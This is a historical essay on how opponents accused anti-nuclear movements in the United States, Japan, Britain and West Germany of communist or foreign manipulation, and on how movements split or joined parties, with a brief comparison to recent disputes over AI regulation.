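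The House Un-American Activities Committee called some of Women Strike for Peace's organisers to Washington in December 1962. The group telegraphed supporters around the country, urging them to volunteer to testify too and inviting them to bring their children. SANE, by contrast, had distanced itself from the people under suspicion.

The House Un-American Activities Committee's transcript, *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1963), opens with a witness who had no connection to the group. Richard Flink, a New York lawyer, described how two Soviet employees of the United Nations had offered him $3,000 for his state assembly campaign if he would talk about disarmament, nuclear tests and trade with communist countries. Flink had told the FBI from the start. His testimony was good evidence that Soviet officials wanted Americans to campaign on these subjects, but it didn't show anything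 about other people who campaigned on them.

Eleven of the 16 witnesses invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination on at least some questions. This is weak evidence that they were communists, because a witness who answered questions about her own membership could lose the right to refuse questions about other people's. The committee's other evidence was mostly old. It had election petitions for communist candidates that some of the women appeared to have signed in the 1940s, and an informer who said she had met one witness at a secret party meeting in 1949. It also had instructions from the leader of the American Communist Party telling members to join peace groups. None of the 16 testified that the party had directed Women Strike for Peace.

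The committee also used SANE's exclusions as evidence. SANE had made them to protect its reputation, but they gave investigators a list of people to ask about. The committee's lawyer reminded witnesses that SANE had expelled Abrams, then asked whether they knew him or had joined the organisation he set up afterwards. One witness, a doctor, had led SANE's Staten Island chapter and left to found his own group after the expulsions.

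Dagmar Wilson, who had started the movement, testified last. The committee's lawyer, Alfred Nittle, began by saying the committee had no evidence that she had communist sympathies. He then tried to show that the New York women really ran the organisation. Wilson told him that "nobody is controlled by anybody" and that they were all leaders. Asked whether she had coordinated the first day's protests, she said this was hard to explain "to the masculine mind". She declined to name other participants.

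Nittle asked Wilson whether she would knowingly let a communist hold a leading position. She said that she could not control who joined and did not want to, and that unless "everybody in the whole world" took part, "then God help us." When he asked the same about Nazis and fascists, the official reporter recorded a muddled answer, but journalists and members of the committee remembered her saying, "If only we could get them on our side." Asked whether she planned to do anything to keep communists out of leading positions, she said, "Certainly not." The subcommittee's chairman thanked her for being so helpful.

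Bush reports that one column about the hearings had the headline "Peace Gals Make Red Hunters Look Silly". The New York Times had a less flattering front-page headline, "Pacifist Testifies Nazis and Reds May Aid Group", which New Histories cites, but the page also reported that her answers had drawn applause and laughter. The pressure continued after the hearings. In January 1965 Wilson was in court again, pleading innocent to contempt of Congress after refusing to testify in a closed hearing, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *HUAC Opposition* (1965).

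Some leading members did have communist backgrounds. Amy Swerdlow, who later wrote the movement's history, was the daughter of two party members and had attended a left-wing summer camp, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Amy Swerdlow*. A week before the hearings, the Soviet news agency TASS also took the women's side in *U.S. 'Witch Hunters' Persecute Women* (1962). But neither Swerdlow's upbringing nor Soviet praise, which the campaigners couldn't prevent, shows that they took orders from communists.

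Wilson's reply worked better than SANE's in the short run. She kept her movement together and made her questioners look foolish. But she had advantages that Cousins lacked. The committee had started by clearing her personally, and its members found it awkward to bully middle-class mothers. By late 1962 fear of communists at home had eased, and the Cuban missile crisis that October had given people a new reason to worry about nuclear war. We can't tell how SANE would have done in 1960 if it had answered as she did.

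### Reagan and the Freeze

Randall Forsberg's proposal answered this charge in its terms, since the Freeze would have bound the Soviet Union too. Reagan still made the charge in October 1982, when he said that the campaign's inspiration came from people who wanted to weaken America and were "manipulating many honest and sincere people". This was close to Dodd's distinction between organisers and signers, and it let Reagan attack the campaign without insulting most of its supporters.

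This time the accuser was President Reagan, a Republican, a month before an election in which Freeze groups were trying to unseat members of Congress, most of them Republicans. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), a television discussion, included one of those members, Representative John Rousselot of California. He agreed with Reagan and recommended a Reader's Digest article about how the KGB, the Soviet security service, had manipulated the campaign. John Isaacs, who was raising money against Rousselot, answered that lawyers without facts or arguments "pound the table", and that most Americans supported a freeze. Republican viewers had just received a cue from their party to distrust the campaign, whereas in Dodd's time the debate would have taken place within both parties.

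Reagan went further after the election with his remark about "foreign agents". *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace* (Peterson, 2011) reports that his spokesman cited State Department reports and three magazines, including Reader's Digest, as evidence. In December Reagan said, wrongly, that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had been the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981. Forsberg's "Call" had come out ten months before Brezhnev's proposal, and Peterson notes that the Republican senator Mark Hatfield had proposed a freeze in 1979.

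Official investigators did not support Reagan's account. Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said in December 1982 that its hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the Freeze. An FBI report released in March 1983 concluded, as Peterson recounts, that the Soviet Union did not "directly control or manipulate" the campaign. The FBI did describe Soviet attempts to influence it, which are easy to believe because Soviet leaders hoped protests would stop NATO from putting new missiles in Western Europe. Reagan was right that they wanted to use the peace movement, but he had no good evidence that they had created or were running the American one.

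### Private campaigns against the Freeze

Some private groups made the charge more crudely. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Freeze (1 of 16)*, a folder from a White House aide's files, contains the Counter Freeze Committee's account of its methods. Its chairman, Leonard Holihan, had earlier helped set up a group to oppose CND in Britain. That group flew banners reading "KGB loves CND" over marches, printed spoof versions of its opponents' leaflets and packed their meetings with its own supporters. The American committee said its strategy was to get "beyond the issue and arguments" by targeting the campaign's leaders and looking for anything illegal or embarrassing.

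In March 1983 it obtained documents from the "Monday Group", in which about thirty organisations met weekly to coordinate lobbying for a nuclear freeze. It sent the documents to every member of Congress three days before an expected House vote and telephoned undecided members to warn of a scandal. Phyllis Schlafly, a prominent conservative campaigner, wrote to senators that the Freeze was "trying to masquerade as a spontaneous grassroots movement". She listed Women Strike for Peace among the group's "interesting members".

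The documents in the folder describe ordinary lobbying, setting out which organisation would approach which politician and when supporters should telephone or hold letter-writing parties. Schlafly objected that half of the organisations she counted were tax-exempt charities or had charitable arms. However, American law limits lobbying by charities but does not forbid it. A Republican consultant congratulated Holihan on stopping the Freeze "in its tracks", but the House passed a freeze resolution less than two months later.

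The charge seems to have had little effect on the general public. Nine states voted on freeze questions a month after Reagan first made it, and eight approved them. Wisconsin, the tenth state to vote that autumn, had approved its question in September. Polls in 1983 still showed a large majority in favour of a freeze. Peterson suspects that the charge still left some doubt, because the Freeze had no single leader who could answer the president. It may have mattered more to Republican politicians, who now had to consider whether supporting a freeze would mean opposing their own president.

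### Similar charges over AI

Some opponents of AI regulation have also questioned whose interests its supporters serve. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, for information about any ties to Musk. Both groups denied that he was behind them. Encode's general counsel said that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications with California legislators about an AI safety law, much as Dodd had demanded Pauling's letters. OpenAI replied that Encode had backed Musk's side in the lawsuit and that this raised fair questions about Encode's funding.

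That October David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. Trump's talk of a "globalist scheme" in September 2026 is closer to the older charge, because it suggests that foreigners would gain control. Campaigners can answer questions about money by publishing their donors' names, but they have no such simple way to disprove a claim about their loyalties.

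## How Japan's movement split between Socialists and Communists

Japan's Communist Party was legal and had openly supported the campaign against hydrogen bombs from the start, whereas American investigators had to search for communists in the peace movement. Many Japanese conservatives had also openly supported the campaign from the start. By 1965 the movement had split into three national organisations with ties to different parties, although Japanese public opinion had not become more favourable to nuclear weapons.

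### A petition that conservatives and communists could sign

In March 1954, fallout from the Bikini test hit a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of radiation sickness that September. In May 1954, a group of residents, mostly housewives, in Tokyo's Suginami ward launched a petition against hydrogen bombs. According to *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty* (Koike and Wang, 2023), the petition spread across the country and collected more than 35 million signatures. Japan then had about 90 million people.

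The Suginami organisers avoided attacking the American or Japanese governments. Their secretary-general thought the conservative Liberal Party and the Communist Party had done more for the petition than any other party. More than half the signatures came from prefecture-wide drives, with help from local assemblies and from national federations of women's and youth groups.

In August 1955 the first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs opened in Hiroshima with a congratulatory speech by the conservative prime minister, Ichiro Hatoyama. Campaigners founded Gensuikyo the next month to continue its work. A year later, the chairs of Japan's city councils called for "a truly national movement". They also rewrote a draft declaration that had credited labour unions and the Soviet-backed World Peace Council, because they didn't want people to think the left was in charge.

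Koike and Wang describe a conflict between *haba*, or breadth of support, and *suji*, a consistent political line against American power. People could support a petition against a type of bomb without choosing between the two.

### The conservatives leave

The choice arose during a dispute over Japan's security treaty with the United States, which allowed American forces to stay in the country. The government was negotiating a revised treaty, and in March 1959 Gensuikyo helped lead a coalition against it with the Socialists, the Communists and Sohyo, the main left-wing union federation.

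Supporters of this decision argued that opposing the treaty would help keep Japan from arming itself with nuclear weapons and so prevent more people from becoming victims of such weapons. Masaharu Hatanaka, a Gensuikyo director, said that the movement had to take up political issues to be meaningful. Iku Nakamura, of the women's federation, wanted to keep the treaty off the agenda of that summer's World Conference because most women did not yet know much about it. She also had to protect a politically mixed membership, since the federation's Hiroshima branch had more than 400,000 members, some of whom held posts in the women's section of the governing Liberal Democratic Party.

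The Liberal Democrats relied on the American alliance for Japan's defence and accused Gensuikyo of running a "fake peace movement". In July 1959 the Hiroshima prefectural assembly, which they controlled, cancelled its subsidy for the World Conference. Naono (2023) recounts in *From Experience to Anti-Nuclear Convictions* that the national party approved, and the cabinet agreed that local governments should stop giving Gensuikyo money. About 20,000 people still came to the conference, more than ever before, but the party's subsidy cut clearly signalled to conservatives that they no longer belonged there. Opponents had already given the movement a partisan label by the end of 1955, when they were calling it "red".

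Liberal Democrats also wanted a "second Gensuikyo". In November 1961 the Democratic Socialists, moderates who had broken away from the Socialist Party, joined allied unions in founding the National Council for Peace and Against Nuclear Weapons, or Kakkin. Its principles were opposition to nuclear weapons in any country, humanitarianism and freedom from political interference. The last principle was odd for a group with party sponsors, but it appealed to people who thought Gensuikyo had come to serve the left.

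### Tests by "any country"

The groups that remained in Gensuikyo also quarreled. In August 1961 the Socialists, Sohyo and the women's and youth federations declared no confidence in part of its leadership. They associated those leaders' increasingly anti-American line with the Communists.

That month's World Conference had also resolved to condemn any government that resumed nuclear tests as an "enemy of peace and humanity". The superpowers were still observing their halt to testing, and Naono thinks the drafters probably had the United States in mind. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing.

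Gensuikyo took three days to express "strong opposition" to the Soviet decision, and added that harsh international conditions might have forced it. The Communist Party supported the tests as a defence against the American nuclear build-up, and thought it "wrongheaded" to put a socialist country's tests in the same category as those of the "imperialist United States", according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. Socialists held that a nuclear test was wrong whoever carried it out. When the World Conference of 1962 refused to protest against further Soviet tests, the Socialist and Sohyo delegates walked out, and Gensuikyo nearly stopped functioning.

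In February 1963 the Socialists and their allies used their majority in Gensuikyo's leadership to make opposition to nuclear tests by any country one of its principles. They also resolved that people who disagreed could no longer take part, as the political scientist Makoto Kitanishi recalled in an interview with Nishimoto in *My Life*. Kitanishi, then an official of Gensuikyo's Hiroshima branch, objected to this as an "exclusion theory" because he thought a people's movement should have room for different ideas.

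SANE had made a similar choice in New York three years earlier, but it excluded only a small minority. Japan's Communists had helped to build Gensuikyo and, according to Koike and Wang, controlled its executive office and local branches. The Communist Party publicly rejected the new principle. At a stormy meeting a week later, Gensuikyo's directors all resigned, and the organisation had to cancel its rally for the anniversary of the Bikini test.

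### Hiroshima, August 1963

The next World Conference opened in Hiroshima on 5 August 1963, the day the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in Moscow. China, which was building its own bomb, denounced the treaty as a way for three nuclear powers to protect their monopoly, and Japan's Communists agreed with China rather than Moscow. In *The Japanese Communist Party, 1955-1963*, a study for the CIA, Taylor (1964) estimated that no more than eight of the 60 members of the party's Central Committee sided with the Soviet Union in its quarrel with China. At Hiroshima, Soviet and Chinese delegates insulted each other until non-communist delegates walked out.

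Ichiro Moritaki, a leader of Hiroshima's survivors, supported the treaty. He was pleased that it had brought the Americans and Soviets to the same table, and saw it as a first step toward a total ban. Union representatives wanted to make praise for the treaty another of the movement's principles. Moritaki tried to prevent a split by drafting the conference's main report with a colleague who sympathised with the Communists. They replaced "opposition to nuclear tests by any nation" with "any kind of nuclear test of any nation". The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *My Life* interview with Kitanishi calls the new wording "rather labored".

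The compromise failed, and the Socialists and Sohyo stayed away from the conference. Radical students occupied the space in front of the memorial to the bomb's victims, and organisers called the police. Akihiro Takahashi, who spoke for the survivors, had planned to oppose nuclear testing by any nation. Officials changed his text until it was "extremely empty", according to Shimotaka in *Nihon Hidankyo’s path to Nobel Peace Prize, Part 3*.

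The women's and youth federations left Gensuikyo in April 1964. Two months later Gensuikyo expelled Moritaki, whom it blamed for planning the split. In February 1965 the Socialists and their union allies founded the Japan Congress against A- and H-Bombs, or Gensuikin, with Moritaki among its leaders.

| Organisation | Founded | Main party ties after the split | Position on tests in the early 1960s |
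|---|---|---|---|
| Gensuikyo | 1955 | Communists | Divided, with its Communists defending Soviet tests |
| Kakkin | 1961 | Democratic Socialists, some Liberal Democrats | Against nuclear weapons in any country |
| Gensuikin | 1965 | Socialists | Against tests by any country |

In June 1965 the Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, published *On Interventions in and Subversive Activities Against the Democratic Movements*, which accused the Soviet leadership of meddling in Japan. By then, the view of Gensuikyo as a tool of Moscow was out of date.

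### Why the Soviet tests were so divisive

In 1954, people who blamed the United States for the arms race and people who blamed the Soviet Union could sign the same petition without discussing whose bombs were worse. After August 1961 they had to discuss it, because Gensuikyo had to decide whether to protest in Moscow. The words "any country" had seemed neutral, and the 1961 conference had readily accepted them when everyone expected the Americans to test first. Once the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium, the same words amounted to a criticism of the Soviet Union.

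A general demand can therefore unite people who would disagree about a particular state's weapons, but only until events force them to discuss that state. Campaigners for an AI pause could face a similar problem, because people who agree that AI is developing too fast may disagree about whether American companies should stop if Chinese ones do not.

The split also had causes other than the Soviet tests. The Socialists and their allies had declared no confidence in Gensuikyo's leaders two weeks before the Soviet announcement. Kitanishi also thought the quarrel reflected the Socialist Party's reluctance to form a united front with the Communists. Practical help mattered too. Naono found that survivors' groups in Iwate and Fukuoka, which Gensuikyo's local branches had helped set up, wanted to stay in the organization until the end. Those in Kyoto and Shiga had received no such help and were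 among the first to want to leave.

### A weaker movement, partly reunited

Koike and Wang report that in a 1975 poll of Japanese people by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, 83 percent said the memory of the atomic bombings could not or would not be forgotten, and 77 percent supported Japan's policy of not possessing or making nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country. But 50 percent had no interest in the anti-nuclear movement, while 41 percent were interested.

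Koike and Wang plausibly blame the Communists' control of Gensuikyo for this loss of interest, but they give no earlier figure for comparison, and the British and American campaigns also shrank after the test ban treaty. It is also hard to call a movement a failure if two in five people are still interested in it. The split may have harmed what the campaigners could achieve together more than it harmed public interest. They now organised rival conferences every August, and a government that disliked their demands could point out that they didn't agree on them.

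Gensuikyo and Gensuikin held joint conferences from 1977 to 1985, then separated again after a dispute over how to run the movement. In 2024 the leaders of their Hiroshima branches told Shimotaka that they would rather cooperate on particular matters than merge. The two groups hold separate sit-ins against nuclear tests at the same memorial.

The original disagreement, over the Soviet Union's bombs, has largely gone. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the declaration of the 2026 World Conference, printed in Akahata's *原水爆禁止２０２６年世界大会 国際会議宣言* (2026), called for an immediate end to both the American attack on Iran and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But by 1991 each organisation had its own staff and allies, and its members remembered how the other had behaved.

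### How the survivors stayed together

Survivors of the atomic bombings, known in Japanese as *hibakusha*, founded a national confederation, Nihon Hidankyo, during the World Conference of August 1956. They wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and government support for survivors. Hidankyo soon joined Gensuikyo, worked from its building and depended on its funding. In the 1957 financial year it received 1.09 million yen from Gensuikyo's relief funds and 2,600 yen in membership fees.

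Not all members of Hidankyo, the survivors' organisation, shared Gensuikyo's politics, or even its opposition to the bomb. Naono notes that nearly 20 percent of survivors surveyed in the 1950s thought nuclear bombs were necessary. Conservatives hinted that they would help pass a law giving survivors more support if Hidankyo left the anti-nuclear movement. In 1962 a rival survivors' organisation appeared, led by the Liberal Democrat who chaired Hiroshima's city council, and Oita prefecture's association left Hidankyo to join it.

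Hidankyo's board had always made decisions by consensus. In August 1963 it argued for almost ten hours about whether to leave Gensuikyo and decided only that it should stay united. In February 1965 the board voted on whether to hold a vote, then voted to leave. It did not meet again for more than a year. In Hiroshima the survivors had already split into two organisations, both called Hiroshima Hidankyo, which remain separate today.

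Hidankyo, the national confederation of atomic-bomb survivors, stayed together by narrowing its demands. In June 1966 Moritaki won its first contested election for chair by 26 votes to 16, against a director of Gensuikyo. Hidankyo also gave up its stated position on the most disputed nuclear question of the decade, removing from its policy one statement that opposed nuclear tests by any nation and another that supported the test ban treaty. Moritaki's critics, who had objected to both statements, accepted the result. Hidankyo then concentrated on the relief law, which everybody wanted, and on collecting survivors' accounts of what the bombs had done to them.

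Hidankyo later became less cautious, and by the mid-1980s it was demanding that the United States apologise for the bombings and lead nuclear disarmament, and that Japan compensate the victims. In 2024 it won the Nobel Peace Prize for helping to establish the "nuclear taboo", the principle that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable. In November 2025 it brought Gensuikyo and other campaigners together to present 3,449,012 signatures urging Japan to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to the notice *Joint Presentation of 3 Million+ Signatures Urging Japan to Join the TPNW* (Thomas, 2025).

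The survivors' age is now a greater threat to Hidankyo than party politics. Tuoi Tre News' *Aging atomic bomb survivors in Japan weigh the future of peace movement* (2026) reports that 91,105 registered survivors were alive in March 2026, with an average age of over 86, and that member groups in 13 of Japan's 47 prefectures had disbanded. Hidankyo plans to decide by the summer of 2027 whether to close or let the survivors' children and other supporters continue its work.

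## Disarmament as party policy in Britain and West Germany

Japan's Liberal Democrats governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, so the Socialists and Communists who fought over Gensuikyo never had to act on their demands. British and West German campaigners had a better chance of winning through a party, because Labour and the Social Democratic Party (SPD) could both expect to govern. Both parties took up disarmament while in opposition, as the American Democrats did before Walter Mondale's defeat in 1984. A party is easier to persuade when it is out of office, because its activists have more influence and it has no allies to reassure. But it can't carry out the policy until it wins an election, and until then its opponents have strong reason to attack the movement along with the party.

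### CND and Labour, 1958 to 1964

CND's founders set out to convert Labour, which they expected to win the 1959 election, to nuclear disarmament. According to the Trotskyist journal International Socialism, they wanted a more political and prominent executive, so they kept only two members of the anti-testing committee that CND replaced. Michael Foot, a leading figure on the Labour left, joined the executive. A Labour government had started Britain's bomb programme, but about three-quarters of CND's supporters voted for the party.

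In 1960, a year after Labour lost a general election, its annual conference at Scarborough voted for unilateral disarmament. Trade unions dominated the conference through the block vote, which let each union cast a vote for every member who paid a levy to Labour. Most of these members took no part in the party, as van Nijnanten (2019) explains in *Parties under pressure*. The biggest unions' block votes defeated the official defence policy, according to The Press' *Opposing Labour Leaders in Britain* (1960). The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) could therefore win over the party without persuading most of the members on whose behalf the unions voted.

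Labour's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, promised to "fight and fight and fight again" to reverse the decision. He could defy the conference because Labour's MPs chose the leader, and in November they re-elected him over Harold Wilson by 166 votes to 81. Gaitskell also described unilateralists as "fellow travellers", meaning communist sympathisers. Challinor, a Labour councillor who advised CND, called this a smear, though he acknowledged that the Communist Party had told all its members to join CND that May. Senators in the United States had made the same charge against SANE, but Gaitskell led the party that CND was trying to convert.

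Gaitskell's supporters set up the Campaign for Democratic Socialism to win back the unions and local parties. Leading Labour politicians, including Roy Jenkins, ran it, though it looked like a grassroots movement. By the summer of 1961 the shopworkers' and engineers' unions had rejected unilateralism. International Socialism's *New Bombs for Labour* (1961) correctly predicted that the next conference would overturn the Scarborough vote.

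CND's Easter march still drew about 150,000 people in both 1961 and 1962, but the campaign had lost its route to power. Hall (1963), in *CND and the Labour Party*, called CND's "love-hate relationship" with Labour as troubled as any in the history of British radical politics. He thought that Wilson, who had just succeeded Gaitskell, had moved towards unilateralism. Wilson became prime minister in 1964 and kept Britain's nuclear weapons. CND had 1,500 national members in 1967, when it first counted them.

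### The return of unilateralism

In December 1979 NATO decided to base new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to remove similar missiles of its own. Britain was to take cruise missiles. CND's national membership rose from about 4,300 in 1979 to 50,000 in 1982.

Labour had lost the 1979 election, and its left-wing activists blamed former ministers for ignoring conference decisions. The party's MPs elected Foot as leader in 1980, and the conference again voted for unilateral disarmament. In 1982 it backed unilateral disarmament by 4,927,000 votes to 1,195,000, though a stricter resolution passed by only 32,000 votes, according to *British defence policy* (Jones, 1987).

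In a 1980 Gallup poll that Jones cites, 26 percent of Labour voters thought giving up nuclear weapons was a good idea and 61 percent thought it a bad one. By 1986 there was some evidence of strong support for the party's defence policy among Labour voters, though not in the wider electorate. This change may reflect voters following the party's lead, but many people who disliked the policy had also stopped voting Labour by then, which would raise the share of supporters among those who remained even if nobody changed their mind.

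These people gained a new alternative in 1981, when four former Labour cabinet ministers founded the Social Democratic Party (SDP), which formed an Alliance with the Liberals. Two of the four, Jenkins and Bill Rodgers, had helped to defeat the unilateralists in 1961. The four left Labour partly over nuclear weapons, but also over Europe and new rules that gave activists and unions more power.

### The Thatcher government's campaign against CND

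According to an online history from LSE, Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government first tried to ignore or marginalise the peace groups, then had to defend its nuclear policies at length. In January 1983 Thatcher appointed Michael Heseltine as defence secretary. He described what he did next in an interview for WGBH's television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*.

Within hours of Heseltine's appointment, CND's chair, Joan Ruddock, invited him to a public debate. He thought it "unthinkable" for a cabinet minister to appear as the equal of "a mob on the street", but worried that refusing would seem unfair. He decided to announce his refusal at a Conservative meeting in Newbury, near the planned cruise missile base at Greenham Common, and had to push through a crowd of protesters to get in. The next day's headlines were about the scuffle. At Easter, when CND held a large demonstration,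 he went to Berlin to be seen with British troops at the Wall, and gave an interview at Heathrow on his return.

In March Heseltine also set up a small unit of civil servants, Defence Secretariat 19 (DS19), to counter CND. The Special Branch Files Project, which publishes police records, dates the unit's closure to September, three months after the general election. Cathy Massiter, an officer in the security service MI5, later said that DS19 had asked for information about the politics of CND's leaders, and that her superiors had told her to extract it from the files. *Spying on the CND* (Cutcher 2016) recounts that she considered the request party-political. Heseltine wrote to Conservative candidates in marginal seats with details of the CND leaders' affiliations. Julian Lewis, who directed a private group called the Coalition for Peace Through Security, insisted that most of this material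 came from his own researchers. Heseltine told WGBH that DS19's work was normal for Whitehall.

Lewis's group printed a leaflet that said CND stood for "Communists, Neutralists, Defeatists". Heseltine made a broader charge in April, when he said that CND's leaders were left-wing activists "ranging through the Labour Party to the Communist Party". Senator Dodd had looked for communists in SANE, but Heseltine also counted membership of Labour, Britain's main opposition party, against CND. CND could hardly deny the connection, because it had chosen to work through Labour.

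### Cruise missiles and the British bomb

Heseltine thought CND did well when it talked about particular weapons but badly when people considered whether Britain should disarm alone. MORI polls support his view. The table combines results from Ipsos' *Cruise missiles* and *Nuclear weapons and disarmament*, in percentages.

| Date | Against American missiles in Britain | For Britain giving up its weapons alone | Against Britain giving up its weapons alone |
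|---|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | 59 | 23 | 69 |
| January 1983 | 54 | 23 | 72 |
| May 1983 | 42 | 19 | 72 |
| October 1983 | 51 | 25 | 73 |

In January 1983, 54 percent of British voters opposed cruise missiles, but only 23 percent wanted Britain to give up its own nuclear weapons regardless of what other countries did. So at least 31 percent opposed the missiles without being unilateralists. Most voters would have agreed with a party that promised only to refuse cruise missiles.

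The table also gives reason to doubt that Heseltine changed many minds. Opposition to unilateral disarmament was 72 percent both when he took office and just before the election. Opposition to cruise missiles fell by 12 points over those months but had mostly recovered by October. Part of the fall may come from a change in the question, which in May let people answer "neither agree nor disagree". The 1981 question was different too, and asked about "American nuclear weapons" in general. Heseltine seems to have moved the argument to a subject on which most people already agreed with him, and Labour's policy made this easy.

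CND and its opponents both learned to commission polls worded to suit them. Laurence (1985) reported in the *Daily Telegraph* that 68 percent told Gallup they wanted to keep the British bomb as long as the Russians had theirs. An anti-CND group had paid for that poll. A month earlier, a Gallup poll for CND had appeared to show more people against a nuclear arsenal than for one.

### How much did disarmament cost Labour?

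In 1983 Labour promised to refuse cruise missiles, cancel the new Trident submarines and rid Britain of nuclear weapons. It suffered one of its worst election defeats that year and did only slightly better in 1987.

| Election | Conservatives | Labour | Liberals, with the SDP from 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 43.9% | 36.9% | 13.8% |
| 1983 | 42.4% | 27.6% | 25.4% |
| 1987 | 42.2% | 30.8% | 22.6% |

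Two academic studies concluded that Labour's disarmament policy hurt the party in 1983. Jones notes that only 2 percent of voters said defence had affected their choice in 1979. In 1983 one poll ranked defence second to unemployment, and the Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on whether Britain should keep nuclear arms. Of those who had thought of deserting Labour, 42 percent gave defence as their main reason. The reasons people give may not be the ones that moved them, but 42 percent is a large share for an issue that few voters had cited in 1979.

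*The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election* (1986) also found that Labour suffered a considerable net loss of votes. It adds that Labour could have reduced the loss, and perhaps turned it into a gain, by emphasising that Britain had no control over the American weapons on its soil. This fits the MORI polls.

CND instead blames the SDP, and correctly points out that the Conservatives' share of the vote fell. Labour and the Alliance both opposed Trident, so most people voted for parties that wanted to cancel it. But the Alliance would have kept Britain's existing Polaris missiles, so a Labour supporter who disliked unilateral disarmament could vote for the Alliance without voting for Thatcher. Disarmament had also helped to cause the split that created the SDP, so the SDP and the defence policy are not entirely separate explanations.

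Britain's victory over Argentina in the Falklands war of 1982 also hurt Labour, because it made Thatcher more popular and made defence a bad subject for her opponents. Labour was visibly divided too, and James Callaghan, its most recent prime minister, publicly disagreed with the nuclear policy in the middle of the 1983 election campaign. One Labour MP called the manifesto "the longest suicide note in history", and critics objected to more than its nuclear policy.

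*Public Opinion Background Note 146*, written for the Conservatives in January 1983, put Labour at about 31 percent, so more than half of the party's loss between the 1979 and 1983 elections had come before Heseltine's campaign began. Unilateral disarmament was already Labour's policy by then, but voters already disliked other things about the party too, so the timing doesn't settle how much the policy hurt it. The policy probably made a bad defeat worse, but there is little reason to think Labour would have won without it.

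### Labour gives up the policy

Labour kept unilateralism at first. Its general secretary said that an opinion poll should not decide nuclear policy. An internal memo for Neil Kinnock, who succeeded Foot in 1983, recommended holding to unilateralism "unequivocally". In 1984 the party conference endorsed non-nuclear defence by about four to one. Van Nijnanten suggests that Kinnock was busy fighting the far left and could not have taken on another fight even if he had wanted to.

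During the 1987 campaign, Kinnock said in an interview that a country without nuclear weapons could build up its conventional forces until a foreign occupation became "untenable". Thatcher used the remark against him, and President Reagan called Labour's non-nuclear policies "grievous errors", according to The Press' *Poll tonic for Tories* (1987). Labour's own report on the election found that voters preferred the party on most issues but not on defence. Other polls also linked Labour's defeat to its internal divisions and the power of the unions, according to The Press' *Labour rebuffs Kinnock on policy revision* (1988).

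Some disarmers thought the problem was how Labour had argued. Anderson, in *Too Little Too Late*, complained that the party had told people the international situation was the same as in 1949, but that it would now defend them with conventional weapons only. Voters naturally asked why the defence should change if the threat had not. He wanted Labour to start making a better case immediately.

Kinnock had decided that unilateral disarmament was a liability, but in October 1988 the Labour conference defied him and voted for it again, by about 3.7 million votes to 2.5 million. The following May, Labour's national executive voted 17 to 8 to cut British weapons only in return for Soviet cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor Abandons Unilateral Policy*, and the conference agreed that autumn. Better relations with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made negotiated disarmament look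 more plausible. Anderson (1989), in *Keeping the Bomb Forever?*, objected that the new policy was unrealistic if Labour still wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons.

Labour lost again in 1992, with 34 percent of the vote, which suggests that unilateralism had not been its only problem. Its poor reputation on defence also persisted after it dropped the policy. In 1995 and 1996, among people who considered defence important, the Conservatives still led Labour by 26 points as the party with the best defence policy, according to Ipsos' *Best Party On Key Issues*. Despite this deficit, Labour won the 1997 election by a landslide.

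### West Germany's campaign against atomic death

The West German movement began as a party campaign. In early 1958 Konrad Adenauer's Christian Democratic government wanted to equip the new army to use nuclear weapons, with the warheads staying under American control. The opposition SPD joined trade unionists, scientists and Protestant churchmen in launching *Kampf dem Atomtod*, or "Fight Atomic Death". Its supporters held mass rallies and called for referendums.

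Adenauer took the SPD's campaign seriously. That April he invited his party's leaders in the state parliaments to a meeting of its national executive, because the campaign was the main item and affected them too, according to minutes published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest state, held an election in July that tested the campaign. The SPD, which led the state's government in coalition with two smaller parties, lost office when the Christian Democrats won 50.5 percent of the vote and an absolute majority of seats. The SPD's share still rose from 34.5 to 39.2 percent, although people usually remember the result as a verdict on the campaign. The Christian Democrats' share rose by twice as much, largely because smaller parties lost ground. They may also have gained some sympathy because their leading candidate, Karl Arnold, had died days before the vote.

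East Germany's ruling party, the SED, had its own explanation. A speaker at its 1958 congress said that the SPD-led state government had wasted its advantage by refusing to hold a referendum, which let the Christian Democrats go on the offensive with a slogan against atomic weapons "throughout the world". The SED was hardly neutral, since it wanted West Germany to stay weak, but Reagan later used a similar tactic when he answered the Freeze campaign with a freeze proposal of his own.

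At the end of July the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against referendums that Hamburg and Bremen had planned. The campaign lost its main tool, and the SPD withdrew from it. In November 1959 the SPD adopted the Godesberg Programme, which recast it as a party for all classes. The University of Warwick's *Opposition to Rearmament* says the programme also prepared the way for a "bipartisan defence policy". Activists who wanted to keep protesting organised Easter marches without the party. The SPD's national vote rose from 32 percent in 1957 to 43 percent in 1969, when Willy Brandt became chancellor. The new defence policy may have helped, but the SPD had also dropped its Marxist economics.

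### The missiles and the Greens

When the movement revived around 1980, the SPD was in government. Its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had done as much as anyone to bring about NATO's missile decision, so campaigners had to oppose the party that had once organised them. Many joined the Greens, a new party that grew out of environmental protest and opposed the missiles.

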